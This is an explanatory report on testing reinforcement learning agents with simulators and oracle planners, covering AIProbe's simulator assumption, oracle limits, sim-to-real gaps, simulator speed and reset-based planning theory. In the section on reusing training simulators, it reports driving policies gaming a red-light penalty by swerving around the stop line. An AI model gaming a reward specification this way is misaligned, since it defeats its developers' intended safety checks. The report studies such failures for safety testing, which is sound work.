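# Using simulators and oracle planners to test the safety of reinforcement learning agents

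## What the simulator assumption says

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts, receives a numerical score for its action, and adjusts itself to score higher. An agent might steer a robot, an aircraft or a video game character. Before deploying an agent, engineers want to know where it fails and why. Many test it in a simulator, which is software that computes what happens after each action, without real consequences.

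*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) introduces its work with the example of a warehouse robot that keeps failing to carry packages from the counter to a storage area. The paper offers two possible explanations. The robot may follow a bad rule for choosing its route, perhaps because its model of the warehouse leaves out slippery tiles. Or a newly placed pallet may block every route, so that even a perfect robot would fail. The failure alone does not show which explanation is true, and the two problems need different remedies, because retraining may fix a bad rule but cannot clear a blocked route.

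To separate the two cases, a tester can build the same warehouse in a simulator and run the robot's software there. The tester then uses an oracle planner, a search program that can make the same moves as the robot but does not rely on its training, to look for a safe sequence of moves to the storage area. If the robot failed but the planner finds a safe sequence, the failure is an agent error. If no safe sequence exists, the failure is an environment error, and the robot cannot reach the storage area safely until someone moves the pallet.

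The comparison takes place entirely in software, so it depends on the software being right. Mehta and colleagues, whose tool for such tests is called AIProbe, state this assumption explicitly: "the agent's behavior and the oracle planner's output can be determined using a simulator." They defend it in one sentence, writing that it is common to assume agents come with simulators because "most AI systems already use simulators for training."

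### States, policies and values

A state describes the situation at one moment: where the robot is, which way it faces, whether it holds the package, and where the pallets are. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as driving forward or turning left. A reward is the number the agent receives for taking a given action in a given state. A policy, usually written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and the tester has to judge the policy that results from training.

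A Markov decision process combines these elements into one mathematical object. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines it in the usual way, as a set of states S with some possible starting states, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′|s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ. The discount factor is above 0 and at most 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

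*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) illustrates transition probabilities with a café robot that tries to pick up an item. With probability 0.7 it ends up holding the item, with probability 0.2 its battery runs out, and with probability 0.1 nothing changes. Mehta and colleagues use a deterministic Markov decision process, in which each action in each state has exactly one result, so a plan that works once works every time.

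A simulator is a program that computes the transition function. The tester supplies a state and an action, and the program returns the next state. Most simulators have adjustable features, such as the positions of obstacles or the friction of the floor. A configuration is one setting of all these features. For example, the warehouse with the pallet in the aisle and the warehouse without it are two configurations of the same simulator.

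To compare the robot with the planner, a tester needs a measure of how well a policy does. The value of a policy π in a state s is the total reward it collects on average when it starts from s, with later rewards discounted:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ is the reward for the next, and E is the average over all random outcomes. V*(s) is the maximum of V^π(s) over all policies, the best value any policy could achieve from state s.

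Suppose a delivery earns 10 points, nothing else adds or subtracts points, and γ is 1. The robot starts at the counter, in state s, and never reaches the storage area.

- A route is open: V^π(s) = 0 and V*(s) = 10.
- Pallets block every route: V^π(s) = 0 and V*(s) = 0.

Watching the robot gives the tester V^π(s), which is 0 in both situations. The situations differ only in V*(s), which the tester cannot learn by watching this robot. The tester uses the planner to find V*(s), or at least to establish whether it is above zero.

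Researchers in automated planning call a state with such a gap a bug in the policy, meaning that some other policy would do better from the same state. *Debugging a Policy*, by Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, builds a testing framework on this idea. A gap does not always mean a failure. If each move deducts 0.1 points, a robot that delivers in 20 moves scores 8, while one that takes the shortest route of 12 moves scores 8.8. The slower robot has a gap of 0.8 but still completes the task. AIProbe ignores such gaps because it compares the agent and the planner only on whether they complete the task, and its planner looks for any safe plan, however long.

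Both values also depend on the transition function, which is easy to forget because the usual notation omits it. *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds a subscript p for the transition function and considers the extremes. With the policy and rewards fixed, the value is highest if every action leads to the most rewarding state and lowest if every action leads to the least rewarding one. In a simulated test, the simulator supplies p, so the resulting values are for the simulated warehouse and may not hold in the real building.

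### What "oracle" means

The word "oracle" comes from software testing, where it means any procedure that decides whether observed behaviour counts as correct. A calculator can be the oracle for a program that adds numbers. For many programs nobody has the right answers at hand, and *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) describes this "oracle problem" as a central difficulty in testing machine learning components. Despite the name, an oracle in this sense is only a reference for comparison, which can be wrong and may not cover cases that matter.

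Oracles vary greatly in how far they can be trusted. If the tester has a complete written specification of the Markov decision process, and the process is small enough, a model checker (a program that analyses such a process exhaustively) can compute the best value of every state exactly. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* relies on such an oracle, though its exact answers apply only to the process as written.

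He and colleagues use a much weaker method. They record how the agent behaves during safety testing, train a second agent, the "challenger", on those records, and start both agents from the same state. Wherever the challenger collects more reward, they report a flaw in the original agent. This inference is sound in the deterministic setting they assume, because the challenger has shown that a better course of action existed. They also write that if the challenger fails to collect more reward, this confirms that the original agent is close to optimal. That does not follow, because the challenger may be a poor agent, and it learned from the agent it is supposed to outdo.

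The same asymmetry affects the warehouse planner. Anyone can replay a plan in the simulator to check that it reaches the storage area, but a failure to find a plan is harder to interpret because the planner may have searched every route or run out of time. According to *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as optimal planning, so an oracle that uses little compute is unlikely to be right about every state.

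Two more terms describe how the tester uses the oracle. Black-box testing means observing what the agent does without looking at its internals. Mehta and colleagues assume they can give the agent a task and watch it, but can't access its policy, model or learning process. Differential testing means giving the same input to two or more independent programs and comparing the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, so the tester can detect an error without knowing the correct output.

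Agreement between the planner and the robot proves less than disagreement, because two programs can share a mistake. In the warehouse test, the planner is independent of the robot but depends on the simulator. It learns what actions do only by submitting a sequence of them to the simulator and observing the resulting state. If the simulated floor has too much grip, the error affects both the robot and the planner, so comparing them will not reveal it.

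The comparison can use a reference solution instead of a planner. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), each test consists of an environment, an instruction, a checker that returns pass or fail, and a reference solution. In one example, an agent computes a total correctly but stops without saving the report it had to deliver. Like the planner in the warehouse, the reference solution gives the tester reason to believe the task was possible before blaming the agent.

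### Three claims in one assumption

The assumption that a simulator can determine both outputs is better read as three claims than as one, because each claim can be false while the others are true.

One part of the simulator assumption is that the simulator reproduces the agent's behaviour. The robot's software has to run in the simulator, receive the kind of input it would receive in the warehouse, and make the same choices it would make there. If the real cameras produce blurred images and the simulated ones produce sharp images, the same software may choose a different route.

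Another claim is that the planner gives the right answer about the simulated task. This can be false even when the simulated robot behaves exactly like the real one. The search may stop too early, or it may solve the wrong task. The planner needs a list of unsafe states, and if slippery tiles are missing from that list, it will label a plan safe even if the plan crosses them.

AIProbe's experiments show that one of these claims can hold without the other. BipedalWalker, one of the test problems, simulates a two-legged robot on rough ground, and its physics software does not always produce the same result from the same actions. Mehta and colleagues could still run the agent and count its failures, but they could not divide those failures into agent errors and environment errors, because their search cannot handle such variation. In the game Flappy Bird, the search was so large that it ran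 out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 configurations. Both results come from limits of the reference, so they are little evidence against the agents.

The remaining claim is that both answers hold in the real setting. The assumption as worded does not mention the real setting, but the method needs this claim as soon as anyone acts on a result. Mehta and colleagues intend people to act, since they flag a configuration as unsafe for deploying the agent when the planner cannot solve the task. Suppose the robot fails to deliver in the simulator, while the planner finds a route that takes a tight corner at speed. If that is the only route, and the real floor is too slick for any robot to take that corner, the test labels the failure an agent error when it is really an environment error. This can happen even though the simulated robot made the same choices as the real one and the planner was right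 about the simulated task. Programmers could then spend weeks retraining a robot for a job that no robot can do on that floor.

Researchers in other fields describe simulators more modestly. *SIRIS* (2026), which concerns research on computer systems such as networks, defines a simulator as an executable model used to "estimate" how a design performs under a given workload. AIProbe's assumption uses the verb "determine", which doesn't allow for error. An estimate can be wrong about the performance of two routing algorithms and still be good enough to choose between them.

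### What training in a simulator supports

Two earlier papers justify the simulator assumption in much the same way as AIProbe. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) proposes to find out what an unfamiliar agent can do by giving it plans to carry out in a simulator and recording the results. It says this requires little, because developers already design and test AI systems with compatible simulators. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) repeats the point in a sentence almost identical to AIProbe's, except that it ends with simulators "for design, testing, and verification" instead of "for training".

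The change of ending matters because engineers who use a simulator for verification have reason, at least in principle, to check it against the real machine. A simulator for training only has to be good enough for the agent to learn something in it. The earlier work also required less of the simulator. It examined what a given agent does with a given plan, and no planner had to determine whether a task was possible at all. Verma and colleagues say of their café robot that the method can even work without a simulator when safety is not at stake. A planner that searches by trial could hardly do the same, since it would have to try a great many failing routes with a real robot.

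So the justification supports the three claims to very different degrees. It best supports the claim about the agent's behaviour, because if the robot learned in a simulator, its software can evidently run in one. But the tester still needs access to that simulator. Mehta and colleagues treat the agent as a black box and assume no access to its learning process. A warehouse owner who bought the robot from another company may well have no access to the training simulator or anything else about the training. Some agents never had a simulator, such as those trained by offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns entirely from recorded data. According to He and colleagues, this method is especially useful in healthcare, robotics and driving, where live trials are costly or dangerous.

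Because the agent was trained, the planner has an environment to search. But search requires things that training does not, such as returning to an earlier state to try a different move.

Passing a test in a simulator gives no support for the claim that an agent is safe in the real setting. *Trustworthy AI* (2021), a survey, noted that simulators often fail to reproduce the constraints and variations that a system meets in use. Thousands of hours of training in a simulator do not correct these errors and may make them harder to see. Mehta and colleagues list gaps between simulation and reality among the training flaws that cause agent errors, but a test in the same simulator may not reveal them. For example, a robot that learned to corner on a simulated floor with too much grip will still corner well when tested on that floor.

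## Why reinforcement learning agents are trained in simulators

Learning by trial and error takes a very large number of tries. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) documents one training run in unusual detail. In its simulator, Gigaflow, a single policy controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in city traffic and learns from all their experience. Researchers call this self-play because the agent practises with copies of itself.

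A full run trains the policy on more than one trillion transitions, each of which is one step by one road user. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tracked the policy's progress on a test road where an obstruction forces several motorway lanes into one. After 100 million transitions, the simulated cars left their lanes and crashed. After one billion, they drove forward and avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes. All of the cars got through reliably only after 100 billion transitions.

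### The same run on a real car

Gigaflow produces 4.4 billion transitions, or 42 years of driving, in each hour of computing. Since 42 years is about 1.33 billion seconds, one transition covers about 0.3 seconds of driving. The whole run therefore amounts to:

10¹² transitions × 0.3 seconds ≈ 3 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 9,500 years

Gigaflow simulated 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. A single real car would have to drive day and night for 9,500 years to gather the same experience, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would need more than nine years. One car would take about a year to collect the first 100 million transitions, and it would still be leaving its lane and crashing at the end of that year. At the reported cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the whole simulated run cost less than $8,000.

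Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe this as 360,000 times faster than real time, but most of the gain comes from running many copies. The machine simulated 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. Dividing 360,000 by 38,400 leaves about nine seconds of driving per world for each second of computing, split among all the road users in that world. In a busy world, each car is therefore simulated slower than real time.

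### The speed of current simulators

A graphics processor performs the same calculation on many numbers at once, so it can advance thousands of copies of a scene together. Ordinary processors used to do this work, including for the simulations in which OpenAI's robot hand learned to turn a Rubik's Cube in 2019. According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), a report by the chip maker NVIDIA, the company's earlier simulator Isaac Gym moved both physics and learning onto one graphics processor and cut training times for complex robot tasks from days to hours. Output still grows more slowly than the number of copies. In *Alloy* (2026), going from 1 to 64 copies of a robot-arm scene raised the output of one processor about 39 times.

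*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators on one consumer graphics card. In a test of a robot arm making random movements, the fastest simulator, Genesis, completed 11.1 million steps per second. Each step covered a hundredth of a second, so Genesis simulated about 31 hours of arm movement every second. The slowest simulator that could run the arm was about 80 times slower. Speed also depends on how much physics a task involves, as the table below shows with figures from *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), which describes a simulator for surgical robots.

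| Simulator | Task | Graphics processors | Copies | Steps per second | Includes learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | City driving | 8 | 38,400 | about 1.2 million | yes |
| Isaac Lab | Arm opens a drawer | 8 | 16,384 | over 1.6 million | yes |
| Isaac Lab | Hand grasps and lifts an object | 8 | 16,384 | over 900,000 | yes |
| Genesis | Arm moves at random | 1 | 131,072 | 11.1 million | no |
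| MuJoCo Playground | Arm moves at random | 1 | 131,072 | 135,000 | no |
| CRESSim-Neo | Cart balances a pole | 1 | 8,192 | 2.03 million | no |
| CRESSim-Neo | Pushing a soft object | 1 | about 512 | 8,860 | no |

The rows can't be used to rank the simulators, because they count different things on different hardware. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, warns that a speed figure means little unless it comes with the number of simulator copies, the processor, the length of a step, how much computation goes into solving the physics, and whether the time includes learning and rendering images. Of the 47 papers it examined that name a simulator of this kind, 19 do not give the number of copies.

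For some tasks, training now takes very little time. The method in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) trains a humanoid robot to walk on rough ground in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. *XMimic and XSoma* (2026) reports training in under a minute on four processors, using a neural network that predicts the result of each action.

### Failures, resets and scores

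Reinforcement learning agents are trained in simulators partly because their early mistakes can do harm in the real world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. An agent that starts with no knowledge has no reason to avoid the outlet until it has tried putting the mop there.

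In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) counted such mistakes in three Atari games. They defined certain events as catastrophes, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. When no one blocked its actions, the agent caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Heavy penalties reduced the number of catastrophes but did not eliminate them. In Pong, the agent periodically forgot to avoid the forbidden area and had to enter it again to relearn. These mistakes are harmless in a video game, and a simulator makes them equally harmless for an agent learning to drive a car.

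Training in a simulator avoids the work of putting everything back by hand after a failure. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they want to use them on a real vehicle. Their simulator resets every 20, 30 or 40 seconds, with new car positions and traffic-light states. One of their policies gathered 630 years of driving. Even at 40 seconds per drive, that is almost 500 million drives. If a person needed one minute to return a real car to its starting point, the returns alone would take more than 900 years.

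A simulator has exact values for everything it simulates, so it can compute the reward without sensors or human judges. In the Tartu simulator, a collision with another vehicle subtracts C(1 + 0.1v) points from the reward, where v is the car's speed in metres per second and C is a weight between 0 and 1. With C at 1, the agent loses 2 points for a crash at 10 m/s (36 km/h), which cancels the reward for reaching eight waypoints on the route.

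Exact values help an agent learn even if it won't have them once deployed. *Isaac Lab* describes a common method in which a "teacher" policy learns from the true positions of objects and then guides a "student" policy, which receives only camera images and runs on the real robot.

### How far the claim about "most AI systems" holds

Mehta and colleagues state, without citing a source, that most AI systems already use simulators for training. The claim fits walking robots well, for which *Isaac Lab* calls simulation indispensable because learning to walk takes so much data.

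For driving, Gigaflow used no human data, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that researchers commonly expect recorded data to play a key role in training. Simulation and recorded data can also be combined, as in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), which uses a simulator that contains 160,147 recorded traffic scenes of nine seconds each, about 400 hours in total.

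Many robots learn from human demonstrations, often because nobody can write a good reward for the task. A person guides the robot through the task, and the robot learns to copy the movements. This can happen entirely on real hardware, although *Isaac Lab* also has tools to record demonstrations in simulation and generate many variants from a single one.

In other fields there may be no simulator. Offline reinforcement learning in medicine, for example, relies on patient records. Testing the resulting policy in simulation requires first building a simulated patient, possibly from the same records. A recommendation system can learn from its live users' clicks, so the running service is its training environment.

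Language models, which power chatbots and many software agents, first learn to predict text, without an environment that responds to their actions. Developers may then train them by reinforcement learning on tasks such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. In this later stage, the agent often works on real files inside an isolated copy of a computer system, which serves as a simulator.

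The statement is therefore plausible for reinforcement learning agents that control robots, vehicles or game characters, but unsupported for AI systems in general. It is also weak for some uses Mehta and colleagues have in mind, such as elderly care. Saunders and colleagues considered it infeasible to simulate humans accurately for many tasks, and regarded tasks involving people as the most safety-critical. Simulated road users have improved since 2017, but *SPACeR* (2025) still lists the difference between drivers trained by self-play and human drivers among the main obstacles to real-world use.

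### Using a training simulator for safety tests

Even where a training simulator exists, it may be poorly suited to safety testing. *Pictura* (2026), which presents a driving simulator, states that large-scale self-play requires steps that use little enough computation to run billions of them, and a simulated world varied enough that the agent cannot succeed by memorising it. A safety test needs accurate versions of the events that cause harm, even if they are rare and take a lot of computation to simulate.

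Ordinary traffic, such as orderly driving in a straight line, makes up most of Gigaflow's training data. The training program discards up to 80% of the samples because the agent would learn little from them. This directs learning towards unusual moments, but it cannot add events that the simulator never produces. Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists obey the same equations of motion as its cars (*SHRED*, 2026), so a simulated pedestrian cannot step sideways off a kerb.

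This matters when deciding whether the policy is to blame for a violation. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tried their policy in CARLA, a separate driving simulator, 20% of the recorded violations involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road without reacting to the car. They attribute these violations to limitations of CARLA. They may be right that no reasonable driver could avoid such collisions, but a planner searching in Gigaflow could not confirm this, because Gigaflow's pedestrians do not move that way.

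Sisask and colleagues found an omission of a different kind. In early experiments, their simulated cars took sharp bends at speeds that would be impossible on a real road, because the simulator set no limit on tyre grip. On a bend of radius r, a car at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. The tyres can supply at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.81 m/s². The highest possible speed is therefore:

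v = √(μgr)

With a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.7, the lowest value that Sisask and colleagues later used, a vehicle can take a bend with a radius of 20 metres at up to about 42 km/h. In the original simulator, an agent could take the same bend at 80 km/h and pass a test. A planner using that simulator would make the same error, as it would if the simulated warehouse floor had too much grip.

Reuse can also hide mistakes in the rules. The Tartu simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and it penalises any car that crosses the line. Some simulated cars learned to swerve into the oncoming lane and drive around it. Counting crossings in the same simulator would not have revealed this. Sisask and colleagues found the behaviour in a second simulator, CARLA, where they inspected 110 red-light violations by one policy and attributed about 16% to this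 trick. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines the offence differently and also penalises a car that has passed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

A lack of variety in training has a similar effect. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 10 maps caused collisions in 42.8% of test drives, compared with 3.2% for policies trained on 10,000 maps. Testing only on the original 10 maps would probably have made the first group look much safer. More training does not necessarily help. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested self-play drivers both among copies of themselves and among cars that followed a simple rule-based model, and the difference in collision rates between the two settings persisted through 100 billion training steps.

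Some simulators are fast but inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues rolled a steel ball down a ramp into a stack of 27 small wooden cubes, recorded where the cubes came to rest, and repeated the experiment in seven simulators. In six of them, the cubes' positions differed from the real ones by 2.5 to 5.4 cm on average. In Madrona, which ran the most copies in a separate test with falling cubes, the difference was 211.6 cm because the simulated floor barely slowed the cubes. Three simulators also gave different results across runs with identical settings. This variation is acceptable in training but not for AIProbe's search, as its trouble with BipedalWalker showed. The experiment covered only one scene on one computer, so the ranking may not hold for other tasks.

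Reusing a training simulator makes testing cheap, and because the agent's software already runs there, engineers can find failures before anyone builds a prototype. At Gigaflow's price, a billion kilometres of test driving would cost less than $5,000. *Isaac Lab* adds that engineers can simulate high-speed collisions and hardware faults that would be too dangerous to reproduce with real machines. They still have to build those events into the simulator, since training may not have required them.

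Engineers can also change the simulator's settings for a test. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the random disturbances in Gigaflow, let the cars make decisions more often and set every road user to put safety first. The policy then averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. But every other road user in that test was a copy of the same policy, and the researchers make no claim about real roads, where other drivers behave differently and are sometimes careless.

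A second simulator can reveal some failures that the first one misses. *Booster Gym* (2025) trains humanoid robots in Isaac Gym and then tests them in MuJoCo and Webots. Testing in more simulators takes extra work, and all three may still share an error, but an agent that depends on a quirk of Isaac Gym is more likely to fail before it reaches a real robot.

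## What different kinds of simulator access allow

A planner needs more from a simulator than an agent does. The warehouse robot needs one forward run, from the counter until it delivers the package or fails. A planner that searches by trial drives down one aisle, finds it blocked, goes back to the junction and tries another. To go back, it needs state restore, the ability to put the simulator into a chosen earlier or arbitrary state, which a training simulator may not offer.

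"Access to a simulator" can therefore mean several different powers. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Access | Tests it makes possible | Counterpart on a real machine |
|---|---|---|
| Run an episode from a fixed start | Counting failures in normal operation | Yes, if someone returns the machine to the start |
| Fix the random seed and replay | Reproducing a failure exactly | None, because chance events differ each time |
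| Edit the configuration | Finding which obstacle positions or friction values lead to failure | Partial: people can move pallets or wet the floor |
| Return to a visited state (local access) | Finding where a failed run became unrecoverable; searching for a plan | Rough: people can put the machine back, or it can repeat the route |
| Start from any state and sample any action repeatedly (generative model) | Testing rare situations; estimating how likely each outcome is | None |
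| Read the transition rules | Proving that no safe plan exists, if the task is small enough | None, because engineers can only estimate the rules |

A random seed is the number from which software generates its chance events. If the tester keeps the seed and the actions the same, a reproducible simulator repeats the whole run, including chance events such as a wheel slipping.

Replay also lets the planner return to an earlier state, though slowly, by restarting the run and repeating the actions that led there. *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards* (2026) analyses this method because physical limits can force a real machine to begin every attempt at the start. Reaching a state h steps away then takes h steps each time, so the same number of steps allows a shallower search. Trying every sequence of 20 moves with three possible actions per move takes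 about 5.2 billion steps with state restore and about 70 billion, or 13 times as many, with a restart for every sequence. Replay may also fail on a real floor, because the same actions may not lead to the same place twice.

A snapshot is enough for local access. The program copies the simulator's memory at the junction and reloads it later, and nobody has to understand the contents. If the copy includes the state of the random number generator, repeating an action gives the same result every time. A tester who wants to know how often a wheel slips must then change the seed after each restore.

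A generative model requires more of the tester, who has to specify a state that the simulator may never have visited. That state may be impossible, such as a robot halfway inside a shelf or travelling at a speed it could never reach, in which case a failure is not evidence against the agent.

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) ranks some of these kinds of access by whether one can imitate another. A generative model can imitate local access, and local access can imitate ordinary episodes. The ranking omits seeds and configurations, and a simulator can offer either without state restore.

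### How many simulator calls a planner needs

The standard result on planning with a generative model comes from *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001). The paper treats the simulator as a black box that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. This gives the planner more information than a single run it cannot undo, but less than a full table of transition probabilities.

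Their algorithm, sparse sampling, chooses one action for one state s. It tries each of the k available actions C times, which produces kC next states. From each of those it again tries every action C times, and it continues in this way to a depth of H steps. It then works backwards from the deepest states, to which it assigns the value 0:

V̂ₕ(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · (average of V̂ₕ₋₁ over the C sampled next states) ]

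Here V̂ₕ(s) is the estimated value of s with h steps left to look ahead. The planner averages over the possible outcomes of each action, since it cannot control which one occurs, and then takes the highest average among the actions it could choose. After carrying out the best first action, it repeats the procedure from the state it reaches.

The number of calls to the simulator is about (kC)ᴴ. Suppose the warehouse robot can drive forward, turn left or turn right, so k = 3, and the planner samples each action C = 10 times to a depth of H = 5:

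(3 × 10)⁵ = 30⁵ = 24.3 million calls

Searching one step deeper multiplies this by 30, to 729 million. At the top speed that Zhang and colleagues measured for Genesis, 11.1 million steps per second, the search would take about two seconds at depth 5 and just over a minute at depth 6. A search to depth 12, the length of the shortest delivery route in the earlier example, would take about 1,500 years.

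The formula does not include the number of states in the warehouse, so the method is attractive for tasks with huge or infinite numbers of states, such as those where a state includes exact positions and speeds. Kearns and colleagues proved that small samples are enough, even if they cover only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible futures, because the planner needs only good averages.

But the values C = 10 and H = 5 do not guarantee a good decision. The proof sets C and H by formulas that depend on the permitted error. With γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a permitted error of 1 (a tenth of the highest possible value), these formulas give a depth H of 79 and a C of about 56 billion samples per action, so the number of calls has more than 880 digits. The theorem shows that the number of calls need not depend on the number of states, but nobody could run the algorithm with these settings.

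For a small task, sampling every action in every state can require fewer samples. *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* (2018) takes this approach. If the warehouse has 2,000 states and three actions, the paper's formula gives about 70 million samples for the same γ and error, leaving out a constant factor. This number grows with the number of states, so the approach fails when there are too many states to list.

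A deterministic simulator reduces the number of calls much further, because one sample per action is enough. A search to depth 12 then needs about 3¹² = 531,441 calls at its deepest level. The planner can also merge branches that reach the same state after the same number of moves. With 2,000 possible states, this takes at most 2,000 × 3 × 12 = 72,000 calls. AIProbe's search benefits from determinism, since Mehta and colleagues assume a deterministic simulator.

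When outcomes depend on chance, Kearns and colleagues suggest taking fewer samples at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors less important, and replacing the zeros assigned to states at the bottom of the tree with estimates of how good those states are. *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (2013) describes later algorithms that skip branches that cannot change the decision. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) proposes sharing sampled states between branches instead of growing a separate subtree from each one, which wastes fewer samples and suits hardware that runs many simulations at once.

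No such improvement helps in every case. Kearns and colleagues describe a tree of depth H in which every state has two actions and only one randomly chosen leaf carries a reward. A planner with only a generative model has to try leaves until it finds the reward, which takes on the order of 2ᴴ calls. At a depth of 60, this would take Genesis more than 3,000 years. A tester who can read the transition rules can look up the right leaf immediately. Most warehouses are easier because the distance to the storage area gives the planner some guidance, but a planner without access to the rules may still miss a plan that exists.

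### What later work has proved about resets

Learning theorists use "reset" for what this report calls state restore. Most of their results are about learning, but these results also apply to planning, because a planner can run a learning algorithm with the simulator as its environment.

Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) proved in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* that local access allows learning under weaker assumptions than earlier methods needed. For example, suppose a learner guesses that an action is worth 5 points, and the action leads half the time to a state worth 10 and half to a state worth 0. The guess is right, but every observation differs from it by 5. In a large environment the learner may never see the same state again, so it cannot tell whether the difference comes from a wrong guess or from chance. With local access, it can return to the state, repeat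 the action many times and compare its guess with the average.

Mhammedi and colleagues' algorithm, SimGolf, starts with a set of candidate functions for the value of each action in each state, which must include the correct one. There must also be a single distribution of states that covers reasonably well the states any policy would reach. Under these conditions, the number of episodes SimGolf needs grows only as a fixed power of the number of steps H. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that no method can achieve this without resets. SimGolf needs too much computation to be practical, so they offer a faster algorithm with stricter assumptions.

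Mhammedi and colleagues also cite practical evidence from Go-Explore, a program that returned to states it had visited in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are hard to find. Go-Explore beat the best agents trained without resets by a wide margin.

Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that resets do not always help a learner that starts with a list of candidate policies rather than candidate value functions. They constructed tasks that work like a combination lock, where one sequence of H actions earns the reward and a single wrong action ruins the attempt. The learner sees each state as one of an enormous number of images and almost never sees the same image twice, so it cannot tell when it has gone wrong. Even with a generative model, which lets the learner choose states directly, any deterministic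 algorithm that picks from the list needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with H. Choosing states doesn't help, because images of ruined attempts vastly outnumber images of successful ones.

They also studied starting each episode in a random state, which many simulators allow. In one of their constructions, some of these starting states can never occur in a real episode, and their rewards are the reverse of the normal ones. Every fixed sequence of actions from a random start beyond the first step therefore earns the reward exactly half the time, so the results give no information about which sequence works from the real start. Testers face a similar risk if they average an agent's results over random starts that could never occur in use.

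Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that random starts and local access can succeed together where each fails alone. Their result applies to tasks with few underlying states, each of which can appear as many different images, and requires that the random starts cover those states well. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) illustrates the weakness of random starts alone with a lock whose hidden key repeats throughout the task. Starting in the middle still does not let the learner work out the key one digit at a time.

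Li proved that resets can reduce the number of samples needed when the learner chooses from a list of policies. With either local access or a generative model, the worst-case number grows in proportion to a measure of how widely the listed policies can spread over the states. Li also found a case where, without resets, the number grows faster than any fixed power of that measure. Because the worst-case growth is the same for both kinds of reset access, a tester who can only save and reload visited states may be at little disadvantage to one who can create any state. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) gives what may be the first proof that resets can also reduce computation.

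### Solving a simulator or using it as a proxy

These powers make learning in a simulator easier, but an agent lacks them in the real world. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that researchers therefore need to distinguish two uses of simulators. An engineer may want to solve the simulator itself, for instance to find the best controller for a wastewater plant before building it. A researcher may instead use the simulator as a proxy for deployment, to find out how well an algorithm would learn while running a real plant. The engineer can use resets and as many copies of the simulator as the computer can hold, but the researcher should use one copy without resets and count every mistake against the algorithm.

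Vandergrift and colleagues trained PQN, an algorithm designed to learn from many parallel copies of an environment, on a simplified version of the Atari game Asterix, with 128 copies and with one. With one copy it learned much more slowly. It also scored lower until they made it collect 4,096 steps before each update, to match the amount of data per update in the original version. In their graph, a simultaneous step in all 128 copies appears as one step, so PQN gets 128 times as much experience per step shown with 128 copies as with one. That explains much of the difference in speed, but the comparison still matters for deployment, where the agent has only one world to learn from.

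Researchers tested resets in MountainCar, a game in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They trained a common algorithm, PPO, and about every 500 steps they started the next episode from a random position near the goal. After two million steps they stopped the resets and trained for two million more. PPO with resets ended with a better policy than PPO without them, and it kept its advantage after the resets stopped.

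The experiment covers one game and one algorithm, and the researchers used their knowledge of where the goal was to choose the starting positions, which they drew from between 0.2 and 0.8. In the standard version of the game, the goal is at 0.5 and the track ends at 0.6, so about half of these starts were at or beyond the goal. The result shows that resets can help, but not how much they would help on a task whose solution nobody knows.

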